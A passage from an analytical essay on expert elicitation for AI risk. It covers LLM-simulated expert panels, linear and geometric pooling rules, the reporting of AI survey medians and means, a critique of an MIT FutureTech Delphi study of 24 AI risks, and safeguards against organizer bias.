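Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether the models could estimate quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tasks and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the benchmarks, so the panels had been using that information,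 not just a pattern in the numbers.

These are good results for estimation, but the test did not cover mediation, because the panels answered only once. The experts' ranges were also too narrow or badly placed. Between 39% and 80% of them contained the true value, depending on the benchmark.

The comparisons with human panels did include feedback. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of increasing ability. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The estimates from GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel's by 5.0 points, and those from Opus 4.1's panel by 12.8.

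In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were close to the human medians for most probabilities but further away for open-ended counts. When asked how many criminal groups would be active if the groups had the most capable AI system in the study, the humans gave a median of 30, GPT-5.1's panel 27 and Opus 4.1's panel 175. Choosing a model is therefore much like choosing which experts to invite, and for a question like this it could change the estimated risk more than sixfold.

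In the ransomware study, feedback brought the members of each panel much closer together but hardly reduced the differences between panels. Simulated experts running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation. The same simulated expert running on different models differed by 4.8 points before mediation and 4.4 after. A reader who saw only one panel's final answers would think the estimate much more certain than it was. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between models.

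On one question, a summary displaced a minority view. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question asked for the mean ransom across successful attacks. The study's designers meant the average among victims who pay, and the human experts answered on that basis. In each model panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the fifth started from $550,000.

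The mediator told the Opus panel that estimates for the least capable AI system ranged from $170,000 to $575,000, with a mean of $254,000, and that one expert's estimate was notably higher. The simulated expert who had said $575,000 cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the simulated expert in the same position kept its estimate and pointed out that the others were probably answering a different question.

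The mediator's numbers were correct, but no expert in the Opus panel had estimated anything near $254,000, which is an average of answers to two different questions. A better summary would have reported that four experts included victims who pay nothing and one did not. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding by reading the models' reasoning, some of which never appeared in their written explanations. When they reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, the first-round median rose from $180,000 to $575,000 for GPT-5.1 and from $175,000 to $575,000 for Opus.

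I hesitate to call this simply the correction of an error, since "across successful attacks" can easily be read to include victims who don't pay. The researchers looked closely at this question because the models' answers differed from the human panel's, and after the change the two agreed. That was reasonable here, but it shows a risk when studies are easy to rerun. If an organizer investigates only the results that look wrong to her, and stops when they look right, her results will drift towards what she expected.

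Reruns are less open to this when the organizer decides on the change beforehand. Lorenz and Fritz also used GPT-5.1 to repeat a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, with and without observations made after the original experts had answered. The newer observations lowered the model's medians by 11% to 28%. Human experts who had already published an estimate might have stayed closer to it.

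Speed and Metwally's hybrid method keeps human experts and adds a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an assistant and independent respondent. They tested it on health and fitness questions. In the first stage, Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert statements. The researchers had told it to use only public evidence from before each statement, but it could still have drawn on anything it had learned about the statements in training. In the second stage, six clinicians and Gemini rated 20 items about insomnia, and their answers agreed in direction on 95% of the items.

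Panels of six senior practitioners answered 143 questions about endurance running and 159 about strength and mixed training. They reached some form of consensus on more than 90% of the questions, and the last expert added no new kinds of reasoning. Each exercise had only one round, although the researchers call them Delphi studies.

The model did much of the reading, but one expert facilitator still made the judgment calls and so had a great deal of influence over that 90%. The same person ran both exercises, set and checked the sources the model could use, and sorted every written justification into categories by hand. The method allowed "conditional consensus" when experts disagreed but their reasons showed that each was right under different circumstances, and the facilitator decided all such cases. This is often a sensible way to treat disagreement about training plans, but another facilitator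 might have found fewer hidden agreements, and no second facilitator classified the same answers.

### Linear and geometric pooling

After the last round, the organizer combines the answers with a pooling rule. For probabilities, the two best-known rules are the linear pool, which averages them, and the geometric pool, which multiplies them and takes a root. If expert *i* gives outcome *k* the probability *p*ᵢₖ, and her weight is *w*ᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, the linear pool is

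*P*(*k*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢₖ.

The geometric pool is

*P*(*k*) = Πᵢ *p*ᵢₖ^*w*ᵢ / Σⱼ Πᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ^*w*ᵢ.

The denominator is the sum of the geometric means for all the outcomes, so the final probabilities add up to 100%. If two equally weighted experts put a risk at 1% and 50%, the linear pool is 25.5% and the geometric pool is 9.1%.

The denominator makes the geometric pool depend on the list of outcomes. Suppose two experts each divide 100% among catastrophe, outcome B (rapid progress without catastrophe) and outcome C (slow progress without catastrophe).

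| | Catastrophe | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Second expert | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Geometric pool | 15% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The geometric mean is 0.1 for catastrophe and √(0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.283, for each of B and C. These add up to 0.666, so the pooled probability of catastrophe is 0.1/0.666, or about 15%, even though both experts said 10%. If the organizer merges B and C into "no catastrophe", each expert gives 10% and 90%, and the pooled probability of catastrophe is 10%.

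The extra five points come from the experts' disagreement about the speed of progress. That disagreement lowers the geometric means for B and C, so rescaling all the means to sum to 100% raises the probability of catastrophe. The distortion grows as the experts differ more about speed. If the first expert gives B 89% and C 1%, and the second does the reverse, the pooled chance of catastrophe is 35%, even though each expert put it at 10%.

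Splitting the catastrophe into kinds has the opposite effect. Suppose both experts put the total risk at 10%, but one attributes 9 points to misuse and 1 to accidents, while the other does the reverse. The geometric pool then gives a total risk of 6.25% rather than 10%. People tend to give a catastrophe more probability when an organizer splits it into kinds, as support theory predicts, so the pooling effect would partly offset that increase. But the pooling effect would occur even if the experts were perfectly consistent.

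A pooling rule has the marginalization property if merging outcomes before pooling always gives the same answer as merging them afterwards. The linear pool has this property because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In 1981 the statistician Kevin McConway proved that, with three or more outcomes, it is the only rule that has the property and also assigns zero probability to any outcome every expert considers impossible. An organizer who doesn't want her choice of bins to affect the pooling step therefore has to use a weighted average.

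The argument for the geometric pool is that it handles new evidence consistently. The experts who said 1% and 50% might both learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their probabilities would then rise to about 9% and 91%.

| | Pool first, then apply the evidence | Apply the evidence, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 77% | 50% |
| Geometric pool | 50% | 50% |

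Unlike the geometric pool, the linear pool gives an answer that depends on whether the organizer collects the estimates before or after the news. The only way to avoid both this problem and the earlier one is to give one expert all the weight. By McConway's theorem, only the linear pool avoids the earlier problem, and its answer depends on the timing whenever it gives weight to two experts who disagree.

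In geometric pooling, a single answer of zero also makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts answered. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than a third of respondents assigned zero probability to the best outcome, the worst outcome, or both. Pooling all their answers geometrically would therefore give at least one of these outcomes a probability of zero. An organizer could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would then depend on which number she chose.

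I think the linear pool is usually the better choice for a forecast of catastrophe built from several bins. The organizer's bins are often somewhat arbitrary, and the way they are drawn should not change a risk everyone agrees on. The case for the geometric pool is stronger for a yes-or-no question, because there are no other outcomes to split.

Even the linear pool breaks one of the rules of probability. A consistent expert's probability that two events both happen equals her probability for the first times her probability for the second given the first. Averaged probabilities don't obey this rule, which is why the earlier example of two experts could give either 9% or 25%. In his chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, Dalkey outlines a proof that no pooling method that responds to more than one expert can preserve all the rules of probability. He isn't troubled by this and compares it to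 the number zero, which everyone uses while taking care not to divide by it. The equivalent precaution for an organizer is to avoid multiplying pooled probabilities together.

Both pools also give a result between the lowest and highest answers to a yes-or-no question. Dalkey describes a bolder approach that treats each expert as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose *n* well-calibrated experts, working from independent information, all give the same probability *p*, and the event had an even chance before anyone spoke. The group's probability should then be

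*pⁿ* / (*pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*).

If five such experts each say two-thirds, the answer is 32/33, or 97%. But this result depends heavily on the starting probability. If five experts each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the starting probability is 50%, each answer counts as evidence against catastrophe, and the pooled risk is 0.002%. If the starting probability is 1%, each answer counts as evidence for catastrophe, and the more general version of the formula gives 99.9%. AI researchers also read the same papers and talk to one another, so their answers are far from independent. Dalkey himself leaned towards averaging, because so little was known about how much experts' judgments overlap.

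### The headline figure

Surveys of AI researchers usually lead with a median, which also lacks the marginalization property. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance of a catastrophe from misuse and the chance of one from an accident, treating the two as separate outcomes.

| | Misuse | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Second expert | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Third expert | 1% | 1% | 2% |
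| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |

An organizer who adds the medians for the two kinds of catastrophe gets 2%, while one who takes the median of respondents' totals gets 10%. Medians for a full list of outcomes need not add up to 100%. In the 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, the median probabilities for the five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, a total of 75%.

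In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean is a linear pool that weights every answer equally, and more than half of it came from the 38% of respondents who answered at least 10%. Of the rest, 42% of respondents answered below 5% and 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%, so together they can have contributed at most about 4 of the mean's 9 points.

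The median is better for a newspaper describing typical opinion, and the mean is better for a government that doesn't know which researchers are right. But a few careless answers of 90% raise the mean, while careless answers near zero can hardly lower it.

Whether researchers' fears seem to have changed also depends on which figure a journalist reports. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell by about a third, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. Answers near the top of the range must have fallen or become rarer.

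Organizers can instead report the share of respondents above a cut-off, but then they have to choose the cut-off. If they choose 5%, a majority of researchers (58%) see a serious chance of disaster, but 62% fall below a cut-off of 10%. The majority changes because a fifth of all respondents gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%.

Because people prefer round numbers, their answers often fall exactly on a cut-off, so it matters whether a report says "at least" or "more than". Most respondents gave extremely bad outcomes "at least 5%", but it would be false to say that most gave them "more than 5%", since the median was exactly 5%. The published paper describes the answers to the related questions about extinction as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. Those could be quite different shares, because many people probably answered exactly 10%.

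Answers to the same question could also support an optimistic headline. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that group also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

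## One Delphi study followed through its design choices

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is easier to examine than most because its organizers explain their design in unusual detail. They tested the questionnaire on six experts who thought aloud as they answered, and published the full severity scale, all the data and a supplement explaining their main choices. They also admit several weaknesses in footnotes.

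The team's headline figure is that 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under "business as usual", where organizations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the team averaged the results. The table shows the five risks the team ranks as most severe, and misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals), which ranks lower.

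| Risk | Experts claiming the field | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
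| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 125 | Below 3.44 | About 17% | | 9% |

### Twenty-four overlapping risks

The 24 categories come from the team's own AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. According to the supplement, the team chose this list partly because its categories were designed to be mutually exclusive. In a footnote to the paper, the team acknowledges that they overlap. For instance, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

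Some categories also cause others. Suppose competition pushes a developer to release an unsafe system, regulators fail to stop it, and terrorists use it to make a virus. That one disaster could count towards four of the 24 risks. The experts handled this overlap differently. One put 40% on catastrophe from governance failure because such failure leads directly to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because the risks that follow from it already cover its effects.

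The count of 18 therefore depends on how finely the team divided the subject. The repository also groups its 24 categories into seven broad domains, and an organizer could have asked about those instead. A domain is at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as any of its parts, so if the experts were consistent, at least four of the seven would have passed 10%. That result would be just as accurate as "18 of 24", but it sounds like far fewer dangers.

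The overlap also makes it impossible to work out the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that chance would be 85%. If every catastrophe belonged to the most likely category as well as its own, it would be 21.5%. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), rightly warns readers not to combine the figures.

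### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale covers ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, democracy and privacy. A risk reaches the top level if it causes more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something like "global democratic collapse". According to an online guide to the data by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts were to use the highest level that applied in any area.

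Under this rule, an expert's estimated chance of a catastrophe can be much higher than her estimate for any single area. Suppose she gives each of the ten areas a 2% chance of reaching the top level, and the areas are independent. Her chance of a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An organizer who asked only about deaths would have recorded 2% from the same expert.

The top level is probably easiest to reach through financial losses. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, its $100 billion threshold is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, while its threshold for actual deaths is a million. The scale also doesn't subtract benefits. One panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future where society as a whole was flourishing.

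The question also doesn't make clear whether the loss must come from one event or can build up over five years. In the published comments, some commenters treat about $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion by 2030. One writes that AI-assisted scams already cost more than this. If losses can be added up this way, catastrophe from fraud is close to certain, while an expert who imagines a single enormous fraud might put the probability at 1%. An average of their answers would combine responses to two different questions.

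The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. During piloting, the team learned that some risks already do more damage than that each year, and raised it to $100 billion. The change was sensible and probably lowered the estimates. But the level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit no level. A panelist noticed the gap and asked which level to choose. The team had decided against a sixth level because they thought it would make the task harder without adding enough precision.

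The thresholds for the other areas of harm are hard to compare. "Multiple countries without power" is an example of catastrophic infrastructure damage, though a one-day blackout in two small countries would be nowhere near as bad as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in, another catastrophic outcome, is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Mismatches like these are one reason for their warning, mentioned earlier, about risks close to the 10% line.

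The scale also leaves out harm to animals and AI systems. The team omitted AI welfare from its main severity chart but kept it in the totals and in the claim that all 24 risks still have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. One panelist thought it more than 99.999% likely that the AI welfare risk amounts to nothing, while another expected harm from people's confused decisions about AI rights. The 5% therefore doesn't measure how likely the panel thought AI systems were to suffer.

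It is also unclear how much of the harm must be due to AI. When Slattery (2026), a member of the core team, announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how the probabilities would change if the questions covered all causes. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might simply have become associated with existing risks because people are adding it to almost everything. During the study, a panelist had similarly asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Asking half the panel about all causes would have helped answer Grilo's question.

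### Five levels and an equal share

Using five levels may have influenced the answers through partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability across whatever options are offered. Someone who gave every level the same probability would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts' estimates for the top five risks ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%, so they may partly reflect the number of levels on the form.

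The experts weren't just giving each level an equal share, since their averages differed between risks and six of the 24 were below 10%. Some individual answers were also far from an equal split. For unfair discrimination, one expert put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe. Another left two levels at 0.1% each.

The earlier formula for the pull toward equal shares shows roughly how much a milder effect could matter. If the pull has strength *w*, an average answer of *a* implies an average belief of (*a* − *w*/5)/(1 − *w*).

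| Strength of the pull | Belief behind an answer of 10% | Behind 12.8% | Behind 21.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.8% | 21.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| 0.3 | 5.7% | 9.7% | 22.1% |

The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons hardly change, because they are already close to an equal share. The count of 18 is less stable, because with a pull of 0.2, any risk the panel rated between 10% and 12% would fall below the line. If the pull was the same throughout, it can't have been much stronger than 0.35, because a stronger pull would have kept competitive dynamics above the 7% it received with mitigations.

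These calculations assume that experts considered all five levels possible, but they may have ruled out the lowest two. "Negligible" and "minor" cover losses of up to $1 million and no deaths, and the question asks about the whole world over five years. One panelist remarked that a single legal brief citing invented cases could cost $10,000, which is enough to exceed the negligible level. If an expert rules out both levels, an equal share for each of the remaining three is 33%. With a pull of 0.2, an answer of 10% would then correspond to a belief of about 4%.

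Giving a random half of the panel a scale with finer divisions at the top, such as $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion, would show how much this matters. A yes-or-no question about catastrophe might not produce lower numbers, since an equal split between the two answers would put catastrophe at 50%.

### Two scenarios

Experts also rated each risk in a second scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", where organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address it. In this scenario, the number of risks rated as having more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Of the alternatives to the headline figure, this one makes the largest known difference, and the team published both figures in the same abstract.

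Neither scenario is a forecast. An expert who expects governments to introduce some new rules by 2030 cannot record how likely she thinks a catastrophe is under those rules. Her own forecast would probably fall between her two answers. If the team had asked experts for their own forecasts, the count would probably have been between five and 18.

Mean severity was lower for all 24 risks in the scenario with mitigations, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. This is evidence that the experts were thinking about the subject, because both scenarios used the same five levels, and a tendency to give each level an equal share would have made the difference between the scenarios smaller. But the same people answered for both scenarios, and identical answers would have implied that mitigations achieve nothing. One panelist noticed a shift of about five percentage points in the answers for one risk and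 wondered how much of it was cognitive bias, given that people like round numbers. Showing each expert only one scenario, chosen at random, would have removed the pressure to show a difference.

The team kept the description of mitigations short to avoid anchoring experts on a figure such as a percentage of GDP. The team acknowledges that, as a result, different experts may have imagined different policies. The study therefore can't show which policies would bring the count down to five.

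### A different panel for each risk

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so they work on AI's harms, unlike the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes specialist knowledge, but acknowledge that forecasters with a proven record might be better calibrated and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

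Recruitment may have added to this. The team invited people from its own database, asked panelists to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let people nominate themselves on a public form. It could track only the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. That suggests around 109 of the 272 panelists (40%) came through the other two. The team says that experts who nominate themselves may be more worried than their peers, but the paper doesn't compare the channels. If those 109 panelists averaged 15% for some risk and the rest averaged 8%, the combined figure would be 10.8%, and the risk would make the list only because of them.

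Experts rated only the fields in which they claimed relevant knowledge, except when naming their top concerns. The number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so no figure in the severity ranking reflects the views of all 272. This spared experts from guessing about unfamiliar subjects, but it also gave each risk a different panel, made up of people who had chosen to work on it. The team notes that these specialists may be particularly concerned about their own fields. If environmental specialists are more pessimistic by temperament than privacy specialists, environmental harm will look worse than loss of privacy even if the two are equally dangerous.

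All 272 experts answered one question about the full list, naming up to three risks that concerned them most. If they had all picked three at random, about 12.5% of them would have named each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Both risks, along with dangerous capabilities, ranked in the top five by concern and by severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity, but two other risks involving misinformation replaced them in the top five by concern. Overreliance on AI came eighth by concern but only 20th by severity.

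Both the question and the people answering it changed, so it's hard to say why overreliance moved so far. It may worry people outside the field more than those who study it. Or experts may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well, such as weaker social ties. Having everyone rate the severity of a few randomly chosen risks, including some outside their field, would help separate these explanations.

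The small groups make the count of 18 less certain even if the design stays the same. The interval for false information, one of the five highest-ranked risks, extends down to 8.9%, so that risk might fall below the 10% line in a new sample. Risks that the panel rated only slightly above 10% are presumably more likely to do so.

Averaging adds another uncertainty because the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. If seven out of ten experts said 2% and three said 35%, the mean would be 11.9% and the median 2%, so the risk would make the list if it were judged by the mean but not by the median.

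Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, reviewed the design, but the paper doesn't say whether anything changed as a result. Two of the paper's 188 authors list the bank as their affiliation, but neither was on the five-person core team that alone designed and analyzed the study. Many of the other authors were panelists, so the long author list shows who took part more than who independently endorses the conclusions.

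### Feedback between rounds

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings and a summary of the written comments, followed by the comments themselves. The summary for misalignment, reproduced in a supplement, is labeled "AI-Generated". It starts with the concerned experts' predictions and gives the skeptics' views near the end. It covers 12 comments on a risk for which 125 people had claimed expertise, so readers could easily have mistaken a few people's views for those of the whole group.

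One panelist quoted the summary's skeptical passage about misalignment and argued against it at length. On another subject, an expert agreed with the other comments and raised a vulnerability rating from "minimally" to "highly". Anyone who distrusted a summary could check it against the raw comments. To measure a summary's influence, an organizer could give half the panel a version that began with the skeptics.

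When panelists returned, their first-round answers were already filled in. This saved them a lot of work on a very long survey, but it meant that an unchanged answer might reflect either a considered judgment or a wish to finish quickly. It may also have limited the effect of the feedback, because panelists could keep their earlier answers by doing nothing. Blank forms would probably have led to more changed answers, but more people might have abandoned the survey.

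Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is good for a Delphi study. Losing the other 58 could still change which side of the 10% line a borderline risk falls on. If those who stayed averaged 10.5% and those who left would have averaged 8%, the full panel's average would be just under 10%.

### Who is responsible and who is exposed

The study's other main finding depends less on exact thresholds. The panel judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies to be the most responsible for addressing them. For most risks, the public's median rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Slightly different wording is unlikely to reverse a gap that wide.

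The definitions almost guarantee the gap, which is one reason it is so stable. The team defines developers as the people who create AI systems, and includes the public under "affected stakeholders", defined as those indirectly affected by AI. "Responsibility" combines the ability to act, the obligation to act and the extent to which someone causes the harm. One panelist thought regulators were "minimally responsible" for fraud, just as judges are not responsible for crimes. If the team had asked about the three meanings separately, regulators might have scored lower for causing harm but still high for their obligation to prevent it.

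The sector ratings are more sensitive to how the team defined the categories. Overall, experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and "accommodation, food, and other services" as one of the least. But "other services" includes civic and religious organizations, which led some experts to rate the whole category as highly vulnerable. Charities might have ranked much higher if the team had listed them separately from hotels.

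The team also reports that experts agreed most about extreme ratings. They reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median actor rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the consensus rule, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly (the supplement says more than 50%). When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be 5, so the group is already close to meeting the second condition. If instead 30% of experts answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the group does not reach consensus because only 40% match it exactly.

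### From the averages to the headlines

The team's ranking of the most severe risks uses a weighted average, explained in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*. If *p*ₖ is the average probability of level *k*, the mean severity is

*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅.

This scoring treats the step from severe to catastrophic as the same size as the step from negligible to minor. A risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm scores 3.5, the same as a risk with a 25% chance of each level from minor to catastrophic, even though only the second can cause catastrophic harm.

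The top five scores are only 0.05 apart, so different weights could easily change the order. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would drop the risk of false information from the top five, since its 12.8% is lower than the figures for misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) missed the distinction between the scores and the chance of catastrophe, and reported that the five risks "stood out with higher probabilities".

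The opening sentence of an Axios article put the odds at one in five that AI would either become dangerously capable with weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". It left out that a financial loss with no deaths could also qualify, though the article gives the full definition further down. On the team's own website, MIT's *Delphi findings* wrongly describes the bars in one chart as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". Experts didn't have to choose a single level, and the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an average of the probabilities they gave.

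The 10% line carries more weight in the discussion and press release than in the footnotes. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call it a descriptive reference level and say that the figures summarize beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. In the discussion, they say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing US guidelines that include rules for dam safety. In the press release, Neil Thompson, the study's senior author, compares the figures with nuclear power and aviation and calls them "a call to arms". Risk estimates in those industries can draw on engineering tests and long records of failures, whereas the 10% is an average belief, on a scale where financial losses alone can count as a catastrophe. It may still be a good reason to investigate.

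The website also attributes some of the team's conclusions to the panel. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says "experts point to three implications", including enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panelists argued for regulation in their comments, but the paper says the survey didn't ask which mitigations would work or which ones governments should adopt, so there is no count of how many panelists agreed.

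Saeri and colleagues check whether their estimates are plausible by comparing them with those on forecasting platforms. They say the two agree "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is a loose test, because an estimate of 10% would pass it against any forecast from 1% to 100%. The study and the Metaculus question also use different thresholds.

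Tournament forecasts are much lower, at 0.01–0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but the team points out that those tournaments set a stricter threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. The same person could give 10% for the lower threshold and 0.1% for the higher one without contradiction. We therefore can't tell from this gap how much more pessimistic the panel was than the tournament forecasters, or whether it was more pessimistic at all.

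## Safeguards and what they cost

Many of the doubts about the Delphi study concern effects its organizers could have measured, for example by giving half the panel a different severity scale. Organizers have a range of such safeguards, but each constrains only some of their choices.

### Safeguards for the questions

An organizer can invite outsiders to nominate questions before anyone drafts the questionnaire. Indirect evidence suggests this would help, since AI researchers who answered an open question raised worries that the AI Impacts list of scenarios had left out. Few people who saw that list used its "other" box, so nominations probably need their own stage. Organizers shouldn't choose questions by the number of nominations, though, because a campaign group could easily send in two hundred.

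Opposing camps can also write the list together. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration ranked different questions highest, so each would have its own to add. Guaranteeing each camp some places on the list is better than requiring agreement on every question, since a camp with a veto can block the questions it finds awkward.

Publishing the rejected questions, with reasons, takes almost no effort and shows readers what the organizer considered and dropped. But it can't reveal a harm that nobody nominated.

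### Safeguards for wording and outcome options

Split-sample tests have the best record of any safeguard here. In the AI Impacts surveys, they revealed differences of decades between forecasts that should have matched. The tests measure the effect of a wording but don't remove it, so the organizer still has to decide what to do with two different figures.

The same method works for outcome options, as long as both forms describe the outcome of interest in the same words.

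An organizer can also let experts say that none of the options fit. Adding "none of these" to a list of three would lower an even split from 33% to 25% per option, which might change the answers for the other three. Asking about it in a separate yes-or-no question would pull answers towards 50%. A tick box with no probability attached would avoid both effects. It would show how many panelists expect something outside the list, but not how likely they think it is.

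An analyst can also try to correct the answers statistically. In principle, models of partition dependence such as those of Clemen and Ulu or Prava and colleagues can run in reverse, from the answers back to the beliefs. Using the simpler formula from earlier, suppose half the panel sees catastrophe as one of five levels and gives it 10% on average, while the other half sees it as one of three and gives it 12.7%. The equal shares are 20% and 33.3%, so the strength of the pull is

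*w* = (12.7 − 10) / (33.3 − 20) ≈ 0.2,

and the belief behind the answers is (10% − 0.2 × 20%) / 0.8 = 7.5%.

A small panel can't support a correction this precise. With 30 people in each half and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference of 2.7 points has a margin of error of about 7.6, so *w* could be anything from zero to more than 0.7. The corrected risk is 10% if *w* is zero and falls to zero by the time *w* reaches 0.5. Averaging over many questions would narrow the range if *w* were the same for all of them, but in Ding and Feldman's replication it ranged from 0.04 to 0.47. Prava and colleagues' model needs even more data because it also estimates how far each answer carries over to the next. For a small panel, it is more honest to publish the raw answer and show what it would become under a few values of *w*.

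### Safeguards for the panel and the analysis

Published selection criteria make it harder to pick experts for their opinions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has standing rules for choosing its panel members and outside experts, set out in its *Decision of the Executive Director concerning the selection of members* (2014). Rules that predate a particular assessment can't have been tailored to it. They may still leave the organizer a lot of choice over whom to include, as in the Delphi study, where many panelists met the published criteria but came through channels the team couldn't track. Letting outsiders nominate panelists reduces reliance on the organizer's own contacts, although nominators may rely on theirs. Organizers should publish how many people came through each channel and how each group answered.

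Reporting results by subgroup lets readers apply their own weights. Suppose a panel has 20 machine-learning researchers who average 3%, 20 safety specialists who average 12% and 20 forecasters who average 1%. The overall mean is 5.3%. A reader who gives the forecasters half the weight and splits the rest evenly gets 4.3%, while one who does the same for the safety specialists gets 7%. With only 20 people in each group, the group means are imprecise, but readers can see how much the overall figure depends on the panel's make-up.

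The main safeguard for the analysis is preregistration. Before any answers arrive, the organizer deposits a dated plan specifying the exclusions, the pooling rule and the headline figure. This stops her from choosing a rule after seeing which result it gives. It also settles small ambiguities, such as the two versions of the Delphi study's consensus rule. Preregistration does not fix a slanted questionnaire, because an organizer can register one just as easily as a fair questionnaire.

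Reporting the results of several pooling rules side by side takes little work and shows how much the choice of rule matters. For the five experts in the earlier example, whose estimates ran from 1% to 60%, the median is 5%, the geometric pool is 6.6% and the mean is 15.6%. Publishing the data lets readers try other rules, but experts may be less frank if colleagues could work out which answers are theirs.

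### What earthquake experts learned

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their rankings of the sites were similar, but Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher, often by a great deal. The National Research Council, which reviewed the guidelines that resulted, describes how long it took to find the cause.

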